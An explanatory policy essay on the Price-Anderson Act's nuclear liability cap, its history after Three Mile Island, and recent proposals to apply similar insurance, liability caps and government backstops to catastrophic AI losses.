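People living near two planned Duke Power plants in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in the 1970s. They argued that it took away their right to full compensation without giving them enough in return. A federal trial judge agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*.

The Court treated the cap as economic regulation, which needs only a rational basis, and found one in Congress's wish to encourage private nuclear power. It also thought the Act gave victims a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, in which they might win a large judgment against a bankrupt utility. The Act provided an assured fund, the waiver of defences after a major accident, and Congress's promise to act if the fund ran out. The Court accepted that any ceiling would be somewhat arbitrary when nobody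 could calculate the risk. It therefore upheld Congress's power to choose such a number without establishing that $560 million was enough.

### What happened after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, but little radioactivity escaped. The insurance pools had people in the area the next day and opened a claims office on 31 March. By 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people. They eventually paid about $1.2 million in living expenses to 3,170 evacuees, although nobody had ordered a general evacuation. At the pools' request, families returned several thousand dollars they had not spent.

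Larger claims took longer. In 1981 the pools agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. The last litigation ended in 2003. In total the pools spent about $71 million, roughly $42 million on settlements and $29 million on expenses such as lawyers' fees. All of it came from the plant's own insurance, which was then $140 million according to the NRC and $160 million according to Arceneaux and colleagues.

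Three Mile Island is good evidence that the pools can get emergency money to people within days. It is weaker evidence that they can quickly compensate people for contested injuries, and it provides no evidence about the upper layers, because no American accident has required retrospective premiums.

### How large is the subsidy?

Critics say the cap is a hidden subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for cover against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get an assured source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Both can be right, because a guarantee has value to the company that receives it even in years when the guarantor pays nothing.

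Economists have tried to estimate that value per reactor. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used the premiums insurers charged for the cover they did sell to infer how likely insurers thought larger losses were, then extended the estimate to a worst-case accident. They put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after the 1988 amendments. In a 1998 comment on that paper, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation and reduced the later figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), estimated the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant.

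These figures differ so much because nobody has observed prices or losses at the top of the range. Suppose the only accident above the cap is the $50 billion one in the table, which leaves $33.7 billion unpaid. If its chance is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, the average unpaid loss is $3.4 million per reactor per year. If its chance is one in a million, the average is $34,000. An estimate based on premiums is much higher. A site with one reactor pays about $2,200 a year for each million dollars of its $500 million policy, and at that rate insuring the unpaid $33.7 billion would cost $74 million a year. That is surely too high, since small accidents are more likely than huge ones, but we can't tell by how much because there is no market for such cover.

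An accident-free record still cannot settle how likely such an accident is, just as it could not in 1965. If the probability were one in 10,000 per reactor per year, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no such accident in 4,000 reactor-years.

### Does the Act make reactors less safe?

Holifield warned in 1956 that companies would take less care if someone else paid. The cap may matter less than one would expect, because a utility that caused $50 billion of damage would probably go bankrupt even without it, and its owners would not bear the full loss. Sharing costs among reactors affects smaller accidents too. In the $5 billion example, the owner of the damaged reactor pays about 1 per cent of the claims through its retrospective premium, whereas without the Act it would owe everything above its insurance.

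But an owner also stands to lose the plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers spent on the public's claims, and the Act did not cover it. The NRC later required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for such costs. This protects the public from an abandoned, damaged reactor, but it also reduces the owner's loss.

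Insurers can offset some of this by inspecting plants and charging more for bad ones. American Nuclear Insurers does both, but there is little direct evidence that its inspections have prevented accidents. Its premiums are also too small to influence plants much on their own. A plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year would hardly notice a 50% increase in a $1.1 million premium. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual insurer that covers utilities' own property, has more influence because the losses it covers are much larger.

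The best evidence for private oversight is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant and give it a confidential rating. Chief executives receive the ratings and can compare their plants with their competitors'. The ratings also affect property insurance premiums. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) argues that this peer pressure improved safety. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the mid-1990s, but INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC also tightened its rules in those years and operators gained experience.

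Retrospective premiums now give every owner a financial reason to care about safety at other owners' reactors, but they probably do not explain why INPO exists. In 1979, when INPO was founded, an accident elsewhere could cost an owner only $5 million per reactor. The utilities had more to fear from the public and the NRC, because another serious accident might have shut down the whole industry.

INPO also needed the regulator's help. Its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

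## Proposals to apply the nuclear model to AI, and the objections

Since 2024 several writers have proposed versions of the Price-Anderson Act for AI. They borrow different parts of it: the cap on liability, the compulsory insurance, the payments that companies share after an accident, or the government's money.

### What the proposals copy

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) contains the most detailed plan. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophic loss. A law might define these events by the size of the loss, the technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or damage to critical infrastructure. Only the developer would be liable, and it would have to carry insurance.

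Trout presents these rules as the nuclear precedent, but they go further than the Price-Anderson Act. The Act waives defences only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" and lets victims sue a reactor's suppliers. Exclusive liability comes instead from the international nuclear treaties.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort for AI losses too large for any private insurer. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would be based on a survey asking experts how likely various disasters are. The survey would use a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. An expert who expects most others to answer honestly earns the most, on average, by also answering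 honestly.

This would improve on the old nuclear indemnity fee, which was a reactor's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one. But a scoring rule can only reveal what experts know, and the experts of 1957 disagreed enormously, though honestly, about the odds of a major reactor release.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a layered scheme instead. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. The paper's 37 authors include staff of insurers and brokers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gregory Allen supports a similar design in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think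 tank. He wants Congress to prepare the government backstop now but introduce it in stages, because nobody can responsibly set its size without data on losses.

Both descriptions of the nuclear system include government money that pays for damage once the industry's money runs out, but large reactors have not had this arrangement since 1982. A backstop of this kind for AI would commit the government to more than it now promises for a large nuclear plant.

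The law article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* applies the nuclear model to fields such as health care and self-driving cars. The case for federal help is weaker there, because ordinary car crashes are frequent enough for insurers to learn what they cost.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the nearest counterpart to the retrospective premium. AI companies would be collectively liable for catastrophic damages, which would give each a reason to watch the others. The word "residual" suggests that the others would pay what the responsible company could not. Retrospective premiums are the same for every reactor owner, whereas residual liability would leave the responsible company with much more to lose than the others.

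Some of these authors have a commercial interest in the outcome. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. He finished his main research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, paid for Allen's paper, which recommends such verification.

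### Could a developer pay for a catastrophe?

The argument for a nuclear-style law starts from the claim that an AI accident could cost more than its developer owns. AIUC's report includes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes this as a risk scenario, not a forecast.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout tested the claim with a smaller sum, $20 billion, which he considers the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that many start-ups could not. His figures date from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since.

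The result surprised him, because his 2024 papers had treated developers' inability to pay as the main problem. He now puts more weight on other reasons for carelessness. Developers are racing for market share, and any safety research a developer pays for also benefits its competitors. Founders tend to be overconfident. A serious accident at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation.

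AI developers would still be unable to pay for much larger losses, but insurance would do little to solve this problem. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI system helped someone start a comparable pandemic, neither the developer nor its insurers could pay for the damage.

### What private insurers will cover

Private cover for AI is shrinking in some places and growing in others. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers have filed to exclude AI damage from business policies, and state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could remove a company's cover by alleging that it had used AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it.

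These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. The developers' problem is that insurers will not sell them enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Specialist policies for other businesses pay at most $25 million to $50 million.

Insurers could probably offer developers somewhat more coverage. In *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon estimates that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. Insurers are more afraid that a fault in one widely used model will lead to thousands of claims at once.

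Some dispute that the market is failing. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that existing policies pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. AIUC's report warns that more than 90 per cent of insurers' AI exposure is in policies that do not mention AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

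Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot giving a customer the wrong price. But the nuclear comparison is discouraging for catastrophes. When nuclear insurers wrote their exclusions, they also created pools that offered a record amount of cover. AI insurers have written exclusions without creating comparable pools.

### What a cap would do

Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, but a cap mainly protects the developer. A policy limit already restricts what an insurer pays, however much its customer owes, so the nuclear pools would have owed no more without the Act.

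Exclusive liability would help insurers more. One company might insure a developer and hundreds of its customers, and a single failure could lead to claims on all those policies. If only the developer were liable, the insurer would at least know which policy the claims would fall under.

Trout answers the objection that a liability cap creates moral hazard by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A cap well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore put more money at stake than there is now. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them reduce their activity.

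He gives the $200 billion figure as an example and shows no calculation behind it. A cap at that level also fits the richest developers badly, because it would protect money that a company with net assets of more than $200 billion could otherwise lose.

Others want strict liability because they do not trust developers to be careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, promotes a model bill that compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a similar comparison to dynamite in *Your AI Breaks It?*.

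Weil would also have courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, to account for harms too large for anyone to pay for. If one in every 10,000 accidents of some kind would cause $1 trillion of damage for which nobody could collect compensation, charging developers an extra $100 million for each of the others would make them pay about $1 trillion in total.

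Trout objects that this would be a new use of punitive damages that might be unconstitutional, that suitable smaller accidents might be rare, that courts' estimates of the odds would be erratic, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers. These are serious problems, but the fee Trout proposes also depends on estimating the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. The fee's main advantage is that developers would pay it before any accident, when they could still reduce it by making a model safer.

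### Would insurers make developers more careful?

The last step in the argument is that insurers with money at stake will inspect developers and demand precautions. The best-known objection comes from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance in 2025. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked little of their customers on security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. The insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed further attacks.

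Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have recently improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and require precautions such as multi-factor authentication. AI insurers could likewise test models by attacking them, which costs far less than testing a reactor to failure. Trout adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage reckless expansion. That is true, but such a premium would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size, which is the fault he found in the nuclear indemnity fee.

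His 2025 article proposes an insurance requirement meant to avoid the competition that weakened cyber insurance. He expects little from a law requiring many companies to carry about $100 million each, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would instead require the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from a highly rated insurer that is not their own subsidiary. Ideally, the developers would form their own mutual insurer. If they failed to, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint insurer.

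Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks some might offer a few hundred million dollars of AI liability cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of that amount, and that the market would probably fail for cover well above $500 million. A nuclear site with one reactor pays only about 0.2 per cent of its cover a year. At 10 per cent, an insurer breaks even if it loses the full amount once a decade, so these prices probably reflect uncertainty more than any estimate of the risk.

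Trout thinks insurers can price such risks because they did so for reactors. He cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. But insurers charge extra when they are unsure, so they may have been cautious rather than well informed.

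The nuclear record supports a mutual insurer more strongly than it supports insurance in general, because the best evidence comes from the utilities' own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Even that institute needed the regulator's help. AI developers would find it harder to open their work to one another because they compete for the same customers, whereas utilities mostly sold power in separate areas.

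### How AI losses differ from reactor accidents

AI has no agreed counterpart to WASH-740. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) point out that researchers have run war games about AI catastrophes, but that these do not systematically estimate the total loss. They propose copying an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury describes an attack in detail each year and insurers calculate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

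The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would be cheap to try. Like WASH-740's damage figures, the results would not show how likely the disaster was. But if Congress used them, they could show whether a proposed cap was far too low.

An AI accident is also harder to define than a nuclear one. Allen notes that the Act covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Suppose a bank's software, built on one company's model and modified by another, makes a ruinous series of trades. Someone would have to decide whether this was an AI catastrophe or a failure of the bank's management. Allen warns that a law that leaves this vague would lead to long lawsuits. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought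 until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in claimed losses.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when customers misuse AI, because a developer has much less control over its customers than a reactor's operator has over the reactor. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers certified by a private body, which the government would oversee, be protected from liability for their customers' misuse. Trout's plan, by contrast, would make the developer alone liable when misuse led to a catastrophe. That could encourage developers to build better safeguards, but it would also remove the threat of liability for reckless customers.

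One model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, so an insurer could not offset them with premiums from unaffected customers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), nobody has an AI-specific measure that could trigger such a bond. The paper also finds that a government backstop could absorb the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced a solution.

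Many victims might live outside the United States. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that national liability laws cannot deal with harm from systems that companies build in one country and deploy in many. A fund created by Congress would need a rule about foreign claims, and under a cap, each foreign claim paid would leave less money for American victims. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI risk when the technology, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good.

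Trout acknowledges that a fund cannot compensate people after human extinction. For harms that severe, his government fee would work as a tax on dangerous activity, and its value would depend entirely on whether it prevented the disaster.

### Sharing a loss among five developers

Retrospective premiums work for nuclear power partly because there are so many reactors. Including the surcharge, reactor owners can owe a total of about $15.8 billion after an accident, or $166 million per reactor. The table divides that total and two larger sums equally, first among 95 reactors and then among five AI developers. The larger sums come from AIUC's scenario and Trout's example of a cap.

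| Loss to share | Each of 95 reactors | Each of five developers |
|---|---|---|
| $15.8 billion | $166 million | $3.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $1.1 billion | $20 billion |
| $200 billion | $2.1 billion | $40 billion |

The largest technology companies could each pay $3.2 billion, especially if they could spread it over seven years, as reactor owners may, at about $450 million a year. A smaller developer might struggle. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe almost $4 billion each, or $25 billion each in the $100 billion scenario. Investors might also abandon the whole industry after the accident, making it harder for all the developers to raise the money.

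With so few companies, each would have a stronger incentive to watch the others. Each developer would pay 20 per cent of the shared loss from a competitor's accident, compared with about 1 per cent for the owner of a single reactor. But the plan would spread the loss much less widely, and it would need a rule for adding new developers. A start-up could hardly accept a possible debt of $3 billion, so an equal charge might keep new companies out. A charge based on revenue or computing power would avoid this but leave the largest companies with most of the bill.

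### American policy in late 2026

In autumn 2026, the Trump administration turned to liability as an alternative to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both preferred existing liability law. On 9 October, the President's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Courts have few precedents for deciding whether a developer or its customer must pay when an AI system causes damage.

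In November the task force changed its emphasis and advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, so that companies would be more willing to report them (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The advice covers action by regulators, not lawsuits by victims. More reports could eventually give insurers some of the data they lack.

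Neither policy resembles the Price-Anderson Act, and the main bills do not seem to either. Allen's survey of state and federal bills mentions no cap on total damages, compulsory insurance or government indemnity. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire licensed verifiers to check their safety measures. Connecticut has passed a law under which courts will give some weight to voluntary verification.

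Ohio's bill would go further. If a verified system caused harm of the kind the verifier had checked for, courts would presume that the company was not liable. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lying to the verifier, or hiding a serious risk discovered later. A California bill would also protect certified systems from some liability. The Price-Anderson Act protected companies too, but it gave victims an assured fund in return. The Ohio and California bills, as Allen describes them, offer no such fund.
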